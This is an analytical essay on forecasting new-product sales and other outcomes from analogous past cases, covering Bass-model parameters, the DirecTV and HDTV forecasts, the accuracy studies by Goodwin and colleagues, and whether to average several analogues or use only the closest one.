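Two products can spread at the same speed through markets of very different sizes. A forecaster can apply p and q to a market of any size because both are yearly rates, whereas m is a number of buyers. Most researchers therefore recommend taking p and q from analogues and estimating m some other way.

Demographic data can provide an upper limit on the number of buyers, such as the number of households in the country. Surveys can then estimate how many of those households would buy, though people's stated intentions need adjusting. One scheme counts 96% of the people who give the most definite answer and 36% of those who give the next most definite. If 100 people gave the first answer and 200 the second, the forecaster would expect 168 buyers from those two groups. Forecasters can base the weights on analogues by checking how many people who gave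 each answer about an earlier product went on to buy it.

Surveys are better suited to estimating m than p and q because people can more easily say whether they want a product than when they will buy it. Even so, many future buyers are imitators, who won't decide until they hear from somebody who owns one. Managers can also estimate m, but they have a motive to exaggerate when their product is competing with others for the company's money.

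Replacing an analogue's m while keeping its p and q also creates a problem. A computer fits all three parameters to the analogue's sales together, and a change in one changes the others. The p and q that the forecaster keeps therefore depend partly on the discarded m.

### Choosing the analogues

The simplest method is to ask managers which earlier product the new one will most resemble. Researchers call this guessing by analogy. Managers may know things about buyers that no database contains. But Goodwin and colleagues warn that people making a choice tend to consider less information than people making an estimate, and that they favour products that are recent or easy to recall. People also tend to keep their first candidates, even after somebody suggests better ones.

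A forecaster can use published averages instead of choosing an earlier product as the analogy. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Its averages, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, put peak sales 6.2 years after launch for every product. Averages for a product group are more specific, but products within a group can differ widely. In Albers's data on household appliances, sales of curling irons peaked after four years and sales of dishwashers after 24. Goodwin and colleagues analysed 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference in p or q between the groups after allowing for launch date, market size and length of record.

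Robert Thomas proposed a more selective method in 1985. The forecaster scores earlier products for similarity on up to 25 factors, covering the economic setting, buyer behavior, the marketing strategy and the nature of the innovation. The forecaster then takes weighted averages of p and q across the best matches, giving more weight to products that share the features consumers value. Like structured analogies, the method makes people examine similarity before they forecast. But many of the factors are vague, finding out what consumers value requires either a survey or more expert judgment, and Thomas tested the forecasts' accuracy on only two data points.

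Nearest-neighbour analysis uses a computer to find the earlier products whose attributes are most similar to those of the new one. In their study of electronics, Goodwin and colleagues described each product by 13 attributes, such as whether it was portable, whether a small business would find it useful, and how many days a person on an average income would have to work to buy it. Leaving the matching to a computer prevents a manager from favouring a familiar case, but somebody still has to choose the attributes. If most of them are unrelated to how fast products spread, the closest match will be similar in ways that don't help the forecast.

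A forecaster can use regression on the earlier products to estimate how p and q vary with each attribute, then put the new product's attributes into the resulting equations. In the same electronics data, q was higher for products used mainly for entertainment and lower for those that a new version would probably replace within five years.

The equation for q explained 84% of the variation among the earlier products, but this is weak evidence that it would forecast well. There were only 23 products, and the computer had picked the five attributes from a longer list because they fitted the same data. Bähr-Seppelfricke's 1999 regression on 20 products explained 85% of the variation, yet Albers reports that its out-of-sample predictions were not very satisfactory.

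Forecasters who use several analogues also have to decide whether to average the coefficients p and q or the peak dates and shapes of the sales curves. Albers illustrates the difference with the video recorder, treated as 40% colour television, 30% radio and 30% telephone answering machine. Sales of those products peaked after four, ten and seven years, a weighted average of 6.7 years. Putting the averaged p and q into the formula instead gives a peak after 5.6 years, because the date of the peak is not a simple average of the coefficients. Sales of video recorders actually peaked in year seven. Up to that peak, the curve from the averaged coefficients gave a present value about twice the true figure, while the curve from averaged peak dates and shapes came within 10%. The example covers one product, and the weights were chosen when its history was already known, but the arithmetic problem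 applies to any weighted average of p and q.

### The DirecTV forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind was for DirecTV, a satellite television service that GM Hughes Electronics launched in the United States in 1994. Customers paid about $700 for a receiver and a pizza-sized dish, then about $30 a month.

In 1992, two years before the launch, Bass and colleagues forecast five years of satellite television subscriptions. They asked managers whether the pattern would look more like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The forecast combined this analogy with a survey of potential customers' stated intentions, but later accounts differ on what the survey was used for. Orbach (2009), in *Diffusion of Technology Products that Keep Improving*, says it supplied only the market size, while the University of Notre Dame's *The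 Bass Model In Action* says it also helped to set p and q.

The forecast for satellite television depended on the choice of analogue. In Albers's data, colour television sales peaked after four years, so using colour television as the analogue would have put the satellite peak in about 1998, before the end of the forecast period.

In *DIRECTV*, Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good". The American satellite industry gained 1.1 million subscribers in its first year and 1.9 million in its second, according to Satellite Today (2000).

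DirecTV's own public estimates were less accurate. In November 1993, company officials expected almost 1 million subscribers by the end of 1994, 2 million by the end of 1995 and 10 million by 2000, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. In March 1995 the service had just over 400,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes’ DirecTv Already a Rival to Cable* (1995). Satellite Today's *Bright Future for DBS* (2000) put DirecTV at 6.3 million of the industry's 10.6 million subscribers in 1999. The forecast of 10 million for 2000 was therefore close to the whole industry's 1999 total, but more than 50% above DirecTV's. The company's estimates may not have come from the Bass model.

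The Bass forecast should also be compared with other forecasts. Around the time of the launch, media analysts were predicting 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000, according to Time's *Cable Gets Dished*. Their prediction was also close, so the accuracy of the Bass forecast doesn't show that using analogues helped. Showing that the managers had picked the right analogue would also require checking the accuracy of a forecast based on colour television.

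Bass and colleagues had only five yearly observations, and these amount to fewer than five independent tests because each year's total includes nearly all of the previous year's subscribers. A forecast that is close in one year will therefore probably be close in the next.

A forecast can also match early totals when its parameters are wrong. If p = 0.02, a market of 10 million with q = 0.45 and a market of 6.5 million with q = 0.71 both have about 1.2 million adopters after three years. After ten years, the first has 8.2 million and the second 6.3 million. Since this was a single product, even a perfect match would be little evidence of how often the method works.

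### Missing early or late sales

The accuracy of borrowed values of p and q depends on the sales records used to estimate them, and many records are incomplete. Some start years after the product went on sale. Suppose a product launched in 1970 and peaked in 1980, but its records begin in 1976. A forecaster who treats 1976 as the launch year will conclude that the product took four years to peak instead of ten, and will predict a peak for the new product that is far too early.

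Sales records for some products begin only after launch. Goodwin and colleagues rejected products such as turntables, whose data began only in 1980. Forecasters can instead use estimates corrected for the missing data, which Jiang and colleagues published for 39 products in 2006. They can also fit the model without knowing the launch date if they know how many units had sold before the records began.

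Other records stop too soon, often because the product is still spreading. If sales haven't yet slowed, the data contain little information about where the total will level off, and the estimate of m tends to be close to the last observed total. A curve that levels off that soon must be steep, so the estimate of q comes out too high and that of p too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien found in 1997 that when further years of data raised the number of observed adopters by 10%, the estimate of m rose by 5% on average, that of p rose by 15%, and that of q fell by 10%.

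For example, if a short record gives p = 0.02 and q = 0.50, an extension of that size would change them to 0.023 and 0.45. The peak would move only from 6.2 to 6.3 years, because the two errors largely cancel out in its timing, but its height would fall from 13.5% to 12.4% of the market a year. A forecaster who borrowed the original p and q and estimated m separately would get the date of the peak about right but its height about 9% too high.

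Forecasters can use older products with complete records, but people may have bought those products under very different conditions. Goodwin and colleagues found higher values of q for electronics launched after 1995 than for earlier ones, even after allowing for the length of the records. Research on successive generations of a technology is less clear. Muller and Peres describe several studies that found or assumed constant p and q across generations, but also a large body of evidence that spread is accelerating.

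Forecasters can adjust for differences that are visible before launch. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products that took longer to get from development to market had a lower p and a later peak. Including this delay significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

Failed products are usually missing from tables of p and q, because only successful ones stay on sale long enough to leave a useful record. The curriculum expert in Kahneman's story, by contrast, could count the teams that never finished. To correct for this gap, Lilien and colleagues recommend including the chance of failure in the forecast. A product that would reach 10 million buyers if it succeeded, but has a 30% chance of selling almost nothing, would reach about 7 million on average.

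## How accurate are product forecasts made from earlier products?

Forecasts made from earlier products are usually far off. In the main test on new kinds of product, Goodwin and colleagues (2013) forecast the yearly sales of 21 electronics products, and even their better methods missed by about half of a product's average yearly sales. They also estimated the size of each market using sales made after the forecast date, an advantage no real forecaster would have.

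### Forecasting 21 electronics products

The sales figures came from the American consumer electronics trade association, whose database covered 97 products. Goodwin and colleagues used products that went on sale before 1995 as analogues and later ones as targets. They ignored the analogues' sales after 1995, which a forecaster at that time couldn't have known. After dropping products with unusable records, they had 23 analogues, including video recorders, fax machines and black-and-white television, and 21 targets, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. Each target had between six and 14 years of sales, for a total of 210 yearly figures.

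They scored the forecasts by MMAPE, the average absolute error as a percentage of the product's mean yearly sales:

MMAPE = (100/n) × Σ |Yₜ − Fₜ| / A

Here Yₜ is actual sales in year t, Fₜ is the forecast for that year, A is the product's mean yearly sales and n is the number of years. Predicting zero sales every year always gives an MMAPE of 100%, so a useful method must score lower. Even 50% is not impressive. If sales rise steadily from 1 million in the first year to 10 million in the tenth, predicting the average, 5.5 million, for every year gives an MMAPE of 45%.

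| Source of p and q | Mean MMAPE | Mean without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own sales, in hindsight | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| The best of the 23 analogues, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Regression on the analogues' attributes | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Published averages from Jiang and colleagues | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Published averages from Lilien and colleagues | 103.1% | 89.7% |

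The top two rows are benchmarks that no forecaster could achieve before launch. The 13.7% comes from fitting a Bass curve to the target product's whole sales history. It measures how far sales depart from any such curve. They depart partly because of random variation and partly because the sales figures include replacements and second purchases, which the Bass model doesn't cover.

For the 30.1%, Goodwin and colleagues tried all 23 analogues on each target and kept the one that forecast it best. The extra 16 points come from differences between products, since even the best match in the database had spread in a somewhat different way. Regression adds another 24 points. That is roughly the cost of not knowing in advance which earlier products will be the best guide. (Averaging several analogues did about as well as regression.)

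Forecasts using Lilien and colleagues' averages, which came from 13 consumer electronics products, had a higher mean error than predicting no sales at all. They were more accurate than forecasts using Jiang and colleagues' averages on 11 of the 21 targets, but very large errors on the others raised the mean, including 402% for personal video recorders. An error that large means that predicted sales were at least three times actual sales.

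Accuracy also varied widely within a single method. The regression forecasts had errors below 30% for four products and above 70% for five. The smallest error was 25%, for digital video recorders, and the largest was 115%, for personal video recorders. The two names usually refer to the same kind of device, but the trade association kept separate records for them, starting in 2003 for digital video recorders and 1999 for personal video recorders. A forecast's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how the product is defined.

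### Why the older products were too slow

Goodwin and colleagues trace much of the error to a rise in q, the coefficient of imitation. They fitted this equation to all 44 products:

q = 0.449 + 0.485D − 0.00862n − 0.0201Dn

D is 1 for the later products and 0 for the earlier ones, and n is the number of years of sales data. They include n because estimates of q tend to be too high when sales records are short, and the later products had shorter records. They interpret the 0.485 as the average rise in q between the two periods.

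That probably overstates the rise. Because of the last term, 0.485 is the gap between the periods only for a product with no years of data. For a product with ten years of data, the average for the targets, the gap is 0.485 − 0.201, or about 0.28, and q rises from 0.36 to 0.65. The last term is not statistically significant, so the exact gap is uncertain. But their regression forecasts underestimated q by a similar amount, 0.26 on average.

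Even the smaller rise in q is enough to cause large forecast errors. Their matching equation for p gives about 0.017 for the earlier products and 0.019 for the later ones, again with ten years of data. Sales of a typical earlier product would then peak after 8.1 years and sales of a typical later one after 5.3. A forecaster who used the earlier product to predict sales of the later one would have an MMAPE of about 50% over ten years, even if they knew the exact size of the market and sales followed the Bass curve perfectly. So the rise in q could by itself produce errors as large as those in the study. It can't explain all of them, though, because it would make forecasts too slow, and the forecast for personal video recorders that used Lilien and colleagues' averages was much too fast.

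Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have made word of mouth more powerful. They also cite Decker and Gnibba-Yukawa's explanation that modern high-technology products fall quickly in price, so their markets grow faster. Forecasters can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but the answer affects which analogues they should choose. If falling prices are responsible, they should look for analogues whose prices fell about as fast as the new product's are expected to. If the internet is responsible, nearly every product from before the mid-1990s is a poor guide to q.

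Six of the 21 later products were types of digital television, in overlapping categories such as plasma sets and high-definition sets. Something peculiar to television could therefore have raised the average q of the whole group.

Forecasters could allow for the trend by raising the q of older analogues or by choosing recent ones, though recent ones have short sales records. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues knew of no research that had tried adjusting q. A forecaster in 1995 would also have had to anticipate the rise.

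### What flattered the results

In the 2013 study, Goodwin and colleagues estimated m, the size of the market, by fitting a Bass curve to each target's actual sales. They used this m in every method, so the study did not test forecasts of market size. They acknowledge that this probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would be in practice, where m might come from a survey of buyers' intentions. Because every method used the same m, the study is more reliable for comparing the methods than for judging the size of their errors.

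The study also left out failures. Goodwin and colleagues rejected analogues with fewer than five years of sales figures, and every target had at least six. They warn that this creates survivor bias and that their results don't apply to products with much shorter lives. Their errors of about 50% are for products that lasted, and a company can't know before launch whether its own product will. If it expects to sell a million units a year and sells 100,000, its error is 900% of actual sales.

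### Would managers have done better?

The 2013 study had no unaided-judgment group, so it can't show whether analogues improve on what managers would have predicted without them.

Goodwin and colleagues offer a rough substitute, based on surveys of companies' forecasts. Tull (1967) studied 16 firms and found an average error of 49% for new consumer products. Kahn (2002) reported an average accuracy of 40% for products that were new to the world, which Goodwin and colleagues take to mean an error of about 60%. On these figures, forecasts from analogues are about as accurate as companies' own forecasts.

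But the companies had to predict how large their market would be, while Goodwin and colleagues supplied that figure in hindsight. On the other hand, the forecasts in Kahn's survey typically looked no more than three years ahead, while the 2013 forecasts covered up to 14 years. Goodwin and colleagues noted in their 2014 review that it is unclear whether the surveyed forecasts covered each year or only a single date. The error measures also differ. Tull's divides each error by the actual sales for that forecast, which gives great weight to products that sold very little. These differences don't all favour the same side, and there is no good way to correct for them.

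The companies' forecasts may have been aided too. *Leveraging Comparables for New Product Sales Forecasting* (Baardman, Levin and colleagues, 2018) lists surveys, expert opinion and the average sales of similar products as the most common ways to predict demand for a new product. It also cites a finding that only 20% of companies were satisfied with their forecasts of new products.

MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, compared managers' forecasts with those from both analogues and diffusion models, though for technologies in decline. Using data on 25 declines, MacRae tested the Bass model, three other growth curves, and an average of the 25 series after rescaling them to the same size and duration. An online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience also forecast the decline of 12 of the technologies.

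The managers' pooled forecasts were more accurate than any of the four growth curves when the managers saw the past figures in a table, but not when they saw them in a graph. The averaged series was about as accurate as the two best curves. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points was at least as accurate as every other method.

This is evidence against a common reason for preferring a model, the assumption that people can't forecast S-shaped curves. But the managers could see how each decline had begun, so the result may not apply to forecasts made before a launch, when there are no sales to look at.

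### Tests on company data

In *Forecasting new product life cycle curves*, Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019) compared forecasts made from past products with Dell's own forecasts, using three and a half years of orders for 170 Dell computer products, about 4 million units. They fitted a simple shape to each past product's orders, grouped products with similar shapes, and used each group's typical shape to forecast new products. Triangles and trapezoids worked best. Newer models replaced many of these products before they had a long period of steady sales, so demand rose and then fell.

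Their forecasts had an average error 2–3% smaller than Dell's own. This reduction is proportional, so an error of 50% would fall to about 49%. Earlier versions of the study reported larger gains. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) describes a working paper that used 133 products and found an improvement of about 9%, and *Forecasting Product Life Cycle Curves* (2017) gives 3–4%. Even a small gain can be valuable to a company that sells millions of units. Kellogg Insight put the saving from the 9% improvement at $2–$6 per unit.

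The gain from grouping similar products was also small. Hu and colleagues' *Appendix for “Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves”* (2017) compares several methods of forecasting 34 Dell products with using one typical life-cycle curve for all of them. The best grouping method reduced error by 2.4% relative to the single curve, while Dell's own forecasts were 0.1% worse than the single curve. Dell's computers were probably already much alike, so there was little to gain from grouping them.

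The same appendix shows how much a forecaster can gain from knowing the total in advance. For one product, Hu and colleagues' forecast had an error score of 0.79 when they scaled the curve to actual total orders, and 3.53 when they scaled it to the total Dell had expected. The error score of Dell's own forecast rose from 0.96 to 4.13. For a second product, the choice of total made no difference to Hu and colleagues' score. These are only two examples, but the first suggests that the 2013 study's hindsight estimates of m could have hidden errors larger than the ones it measured.

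Baardman and colleagues report much bigger improvements, using data from Johnson & Johnson's consumer business and a large fashion retailer. Practitioners in these industries often pick a set of comparable products and average their past sales. Baardman and colleagues' algorithm instead sorts past products into groups while estimating an equation for each group's sales. Compared with several methods used in practice, it improved the average percentage error by 20–70%. It improved the weighted version, which divides the total error by total sales, by 10–60%. (For a single product, the weighted version is the same as the MMAPE.)

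*Data-driven decision making in online and offline retail* (2020), a thesis by Baardman's co-author Singhvi, describes a similar method tested on data from the same two kinds of business. It reduced weighted error by 5–15%, but this was relative to state-of-the-art prediction methods, and a new method looks better when compared with a weak one. None of these figures shows how such a method compares with a manager's unaided forecast.

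Machine learning can also help forecasters choose p and q. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-launch new product demand forecasting using the Bass model*, built one database of past products' attributes and another of how those products spread, then used six algorithms to predict p and q from the attributes. Most of the algorithms beat the conventional way of using analogues, and a combination of them did better still. They applied the method to 3D television. The last major manufacturers stopped making 3D sets in 2017, which a forecaster couldn't have predicted from the p and q of successful products.

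Researchers are still looking for better ways to pool data across products. *Sales Forecasting for New Products Using Homogeneity-Based Clustering and Ensemble Method* (2025) groups similar products and combines several models' forecasts. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare part demand forecasting in every phase*, pool data across products to fit the Bass model to spare parts with a short sales history. This is easier than forecasting before launch, because some sales data already exist.

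Many of the other methods have had hardly any testing. Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review describes an elaborate model of demand for a brand of golf club. The model's developers said it gave better forecasts, but they had tested it on only three data points and apparently had not compared it with any other method.

### The case of high-definition television

Even a single forecast can be hard to check, as the case of high-definition television (HDTV) shows. HDTV has 720 to 1,080 lines of resolution, according to Carey (2010), compared with 525 in the older American standard. By the early 1990s, the US government was under pressure to fund the technology, and three published forecasts of its sales differed widely.

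Bayus (1993), in *High-Definition Television*, used earlier products to choose between three forecasts for HDTV. Bayus grouped past products by how they had spread and by how companies had made and marketed them, then checked each forecast against these groups. One of the three was consistent with the history of home appliances, contrary to an earlier evaluation by the Congressional Budget Office. But HDTV was not yet on sale, so Bayus could not check whether that forecast was accurate.

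The three forecasts assumed a launch in the mid-1990s, which was slightly too early. *Technology adoption shows faster uptake and increased fragmentation* (2009), by the market research firm Forrester, implies that the first HDTVs went on sale in about 1997. By 2009, 49% of American households with a television had an HDTV, and Forrester expected 57% in 2010. HDTV therefore took about 13 years to reach half of households, compared with nearly 20 for colour television.

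Colour television would have been an obvious analogue, but on these figures it spread too slowly. In Albers's data, however, its sales peaked after only four years, which would make it much too fast. Albers's series probably starts when sales took off, while Forrester's count starts at the launch. A forecaster using colour television as the analogue could therefore have predicted growth that was too slow or too fast, depending on the starting point used.

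The 2013 study has a similar problem with HDTV. Its sales figures start in 2003, about six years after the launch. Goodwin and colleagues rejected potential analogues whose records clearly started years late, but they mention no such rule for targets. If a share F₀ of eventual buyers already owns the product when the record starts, the remaining buyers follow a Bass curve with different coefficients:

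p′ = p + qF₀ and q′ = q(1 − F₀)

With p = 0.02, q = 0.45 and 5% of buyers already owning the product when the record begins, p′ is 0.043 and q′ is 0.43. The apparent p has more than doubled because new buyers already have owners to imitate. A forecaster who borrows p from a product with a complete record will expect sales to start more slowly than they do. But records that start late can't explain why the newer products had a higher q, because they make q look lower.

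HDTV sales from 2003 were very regular, and a Bass curve fitted to them in hindsight had an error of 3%. The error was 47% when p and q came from regression, and 48% and 93% when they came from the two sets of published averages. The Bass model described the product well, but forecasters would have failed because they had the wrong p and q.

The speed of HDTV's adoption also depended partly on factors specific to it. *Modeling the Evolution of Markets with Indirect Network Externalities* (1999) applied a model of demand to American digital television and found that forecasts would be seriously wrong if they ignored the companies that supply complementary products, which for television are programmes. In the late 1990s, Forrester compared digital television with the adoption curves of colour television, video recorders and CD players. According to the trade publication TWICE, it concluded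 that demand "will sputter until prices fall" to around $2,000, about 60% below what the first sets cost. Both the supply of programmes and the price of sets could change after launch, but a forecaster who borrows p and q from an earlier product fixes the speed of adoption in advance.

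## Is it better to use the closest case or to average several?

The better choice depends on how well the forecaster can tell which case is closest. In the conflict study, the analogues that experts rated most similar pointed to the right outcome much more often than their other analogues did, and using only the closest case was more accurate than pooling. In the product study, the product that a computer judged most similar predicted barely better than one picked at random, and averaging several products worked better. Neither study tried the other's way of judging similarity, so this explanation rests on comparing the details of the two studies.

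### Four ways of pooling the conflict analogues

Green and Armstrong based their main forecasts on each expert's top-rated analogue. If an expert listed two disputes that ended in a settlement, each rated 4 out of 10 for similarity, and one that ended in a strike, rated 7, the forecast would be a strike. They also tried four rules that used all 210 analogues.

| Rule | Settlement | Strike | Accuracy in the study |
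|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top-rated analogue | – | 7 | 46% |
| Count the analogues for each outcome | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| Add up the ratings for each outcome | 8 | 7 | 39% |
| Divide the three analogues in proportion to total ratings | 1.6 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Divide the three analogues in proportion to average ratings | 1.1 | 1.9 | 39% |

Counting the analogues that support each outcome ignores their similarity ratings. Adding up the ratings gives similar cases more influence, but two weak analogues can still outweigh a strong one. Dividing the forecast among the outcomes in proportion to their total ratings avoids choosing just one. Averaging the ratings for each outcome prevents it from gaining support just because the expert listed many poor matches for it.

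The four pooled results are not fully independent. All four rules use the same analogues, and they produce the same answer as the main rule whenever an expert supplied only one analogue, which happened in 53 of 97 cases.

These rules also don't show how accurate a panel of experts would be if it voted. A panel would make one forecast for each of the eight conflicts, so its accuracy would have to be a multiple of 12.5% and could not be 39% or 40%. Green and Armstrong seem to have applied the rules to each expert separately and counted an expert who gave three analogues as three forecasts. Under that scoring, the result for pooling mostly measures how good the average analogue is.

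### Is the problem that outcomes can't be averaged?

Part of the explanation is that a strike and a settlement have no midpoint, but voting can improve forecasts of categories too. Voting works when the analogues are about equally accurate, and these were not. Among experts who recalled several cases, the top-rated analogues were right 56% of the time, but the overall average implies that the lower-rated ones were right only about a third of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

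Whether pooling helps depends on how much more accurate the top-rated analogue is than the others. In a hypothetical conflict with four possible outcomes, an expert has three analogues and lets them vote, following the top-rated one if all three disagree. The analogues err independently, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three outcomes. If the top-rated analogue is right 56% of the time and the other two are each right a third of the time, the vote is right about 53% of the time, so the expert should use the top-rated one alone. If all three are right 41% of the time, the same average accuracy as before, the vote is right 46% of the time and pooling helps.

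The experts' ratings apparently contained useful information. But the experts knew how their analogues had ended when they rated them, and may have given the highest rating to whichever case matched their hunch about the target. The top-rated analogue would then only reflect an unaided forecast. Hunches are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the experts' own final forecasts were less accurate than the rule.

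Weighting by similarity surprisingly did no better than simple counting, but proportional weights are a weak way to use the ratings. An expert who rates three cases 8, 4 and 3 for similarity gives the most similar one 53% of the weight, compared with 33% under counting. With analogues as unequal as these, the extra weight adds only a few points of accuracy, and it adds nothing for experts with one analogue.

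### Nearest products and random ones

Goodwin and colleagues tested the same choice on their 21 electronics products. They scored each product on 13 attributes and measured its distance from each of the 23 earlier products. When they used the nearest three, they gave the closest product half the weight and the other two a quarter each. When they used the nearest five, they took a simple average of p and q. They also drew products at random 1,000 times to see how well a forecaster would do without considering similarity.

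| Earlier products used | Mean MMAPE | Mean without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| The nearest | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| The nearest three | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The nearest five | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| All 23 | 53.3% | 50.5% |

Goodwin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between using the nearest product and using a random one (P = 0.33). Their figures for individual products slightly favor the nearest product, which beat the average random pick on 15 of the 21 targets. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time, or 8% counting equally lopsided results in the other direction. But the nearest product could also do much worse. For DVD players, it gave an error of 113%, compared with 50.5% for a random product and 26.7% for the average of all 23.

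Averaging all 23 products beat using the single nearest product on 17 of the 21 targets. Similarity seems to have been more useful for choosing a group than for choosing one product. Averaging the nearest five beat averaging all 23 on 15 targets, lost on five and tied on one. The two methods' mean errors are equal only because of personal video recorders, where the nearest five had an error of 202%. Goodwin and colleagues report that the smaller groups and regression did significantly better than using all the products (P = 0.041), but advise caution because they made many comparisons. They also found no strong evidence that the nearest five beat five random products, so much of the gain came from averaging alone.

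Most of the benefit of averaging random products came from the first five or six. If the products' q values vary independently around the typical value, averaging five removes 80% of the variance and averaging all 23 removes 96%. Averaging does not remove an error that the products share. Almost all the earlier products came from a period when q was lower, so adding more of them could not correct the forecasts for the later rise in q.

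### Why the computer chose poorly

The distance measure, Gower's coefficient, counts a mismatch on a yes/no attribute as a full point and a numerical difference as a fraction of the largest difference in the data. Nine of the 13 attributes were yes/no, so these had a large influence on which product was nearest.

In the regressions on the same products, only two of the nine yes/no questions helped to explain p or q, but the distance measure weighted all nine equally. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant attributes may have cancelled out the benefit of the relevant ones.

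An expert comparing two disputes can ignore irrelevant features without listing them, and can notice that the same pressures shaped both. This might explain why ratings worked better than attributes, but nobody asked experts to rate the electronics products, and people choosing analogues have biases too. A better measure of similarity could have helped, since the best single product for each target, chosen in hindsight, gave an error of 30.1%, far below that of any average. Some of that advantage is luck, because it comes from picking the best of 23 guesses after the outcome is known.

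For quantities, the choice comes down to two kinds of error. Less similar cases may differ from the target in a consistent direction, which I'll call bias b, while each case also has random differences with variance σ². If those random differences are independent, the expected squared error from averaging k cases is

b² + σ²/k

Suppose the closest case has no bias and the average of the nearest five has a bias of 6 points. If the random differences between cases have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected squared error is 100 for the closest case and 56 for the average, of which 36 comes from bias and 20 from random variation. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the closest case is better, with an expected squared error of 9 compared with about 38 for the average. A forecaster should therefore average more cases when individual outcomes are erratic, and fewer when outcomes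 change sharply with similarity.

### Films and private equity

Forecasters can also average many cases while giving the most similar ones more weight. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) call this similarity-based forecasting. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, they found that it predicted film revenues better than regression models did.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, describe the test. It covered 19 films released widely in cinemas. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, then rated its similarity to earlier films in online surveys. The forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by similarity:

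forecast = Σ(sᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity rating of earlier film i and Rᵢ is its revenue. For example, if three earlier films made $20 million, $60 million and $200 million and had similarity ratings of 8, 4 and 2, the forecast would be $57 million. Using only the closest film would give $20 million, and a simple average of all three would give $93 million.

According to Courtney and colleagues, these forecasts were on average "twice as accurate" as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The weights may help with those films because one blockbuster can dominate a simple average. But 19 films is a small sample, and showing that the weights improved accuracy would require comparing these forecasts with the simple average and the closest film for the same 19 targets. The ratings also came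 from many people, whose mistakes would partly cancel out, whereas each rating in the conflict study came from one expert.

Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class worked better than a few analogues familiar to the decision maker. The two methods differ in how people choose the cases as well as in how many they use, so this isn't a clean test of averaging. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity team expected a median return of about 50% on an investment it already held, then found that this was more than double the return on similar investments. This is a good reason to doubt the estimate, but the investment was still running, so its final return wasn't yet known and couldn't be compared with either figure.

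Few executives seem to consult a reference class unprompted. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one analogue to forecast a film's revenue and had never used more than two.

### Choosing similar companies

The largest test of how to choose similar cases is Theising, Wied and Ziggel's *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (2021), which used records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. They object that the conflict and film studies relied on subjective choices, which favour cases that come to mind easily.

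Theising and colleagues rank past firms on one characteristic, such as profit margin, and take the 1%, 2.5% or 5% closest to the target firm as the reference class. The later sales growth of those firms, which must already be known at the time of the forecast, gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. They tried 27 characteristics and required at least 20 cases in each class.

They scored the ranges by checking, for example, whether 10% of firms really did grow more slowly than the 10th percentile of their class. The score adds up the gaps at nine such points, so lower is better. For growth over one year, the best scores for each way of choosing cases were:

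| Basis for choosing similar firms | Total gap |
|---|---|
| Change in operating margin over six years | 0.0155 |
| Current operating margin | 0.0279 |
| Sales, in 11 size groups | 0.0516 |
| Broad industry | 0.0653 |
| Narrow industry | 0.0935 |

The best score means an average gap of only 0.17 percentage points. Choosing comparison companies by industry did worst, although industry is the obvious basis for comparison. The size of the class made little difference, but the classes were already large. The published percentages for the manufacturer 3M's five-year forecast imply that its class had 605 members, even though it used only the closest 1%. We therefore can't tell from this test whether using one case is better than using five.

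The score also doesn't directly measure how useful the forecasts are. If growth rates were stable over time, a forecaster could score almost perfectly by giving every firm the same range, based on all past firms, without identifying which firms would grow faster. Similarity shifted the forecasts somewhat. In an example for 2018, median predicted growth was about zero for firms near the bottom of the ranking by margin change and 4.7% for those near the top. But the standard deviation of growth within each group was 27 to 29 points, so the forecasts for any one firm were still very uncertain.

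Matching firms on a single characteristic can leave out relevant information, as the case of Amazon shows. In 2018, 43 analysts forecast that its sales would grow by 14% to 23% the following year. These forecasts fell between the 77th and 88th percentiles of Amazon's reference class, and Theising and colleagues say that analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. But they had matched Amazon to other firms only by the change in its margin, ignoring its long record of fast growth, which could justify the optimism. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) extends the method to match firms on several characteristics at once.

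With enough past data, a forecaster can test whether weighting analogues by similarity predicts past outcomes better than a simple average, and keep the weights only if it does. A forecaster could run this test on the method in *forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, which predicts a company's earnings from those of firms with similar past performance. Someone forecasting a strike or a takeover rarely has enough past cases for such a test. The measured evidence for trusting the top-rated analogue in those forecasts comes from 44 questionnaires about eight conflicts.

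## Can the adoption of AI be forecast from earlier technologies?

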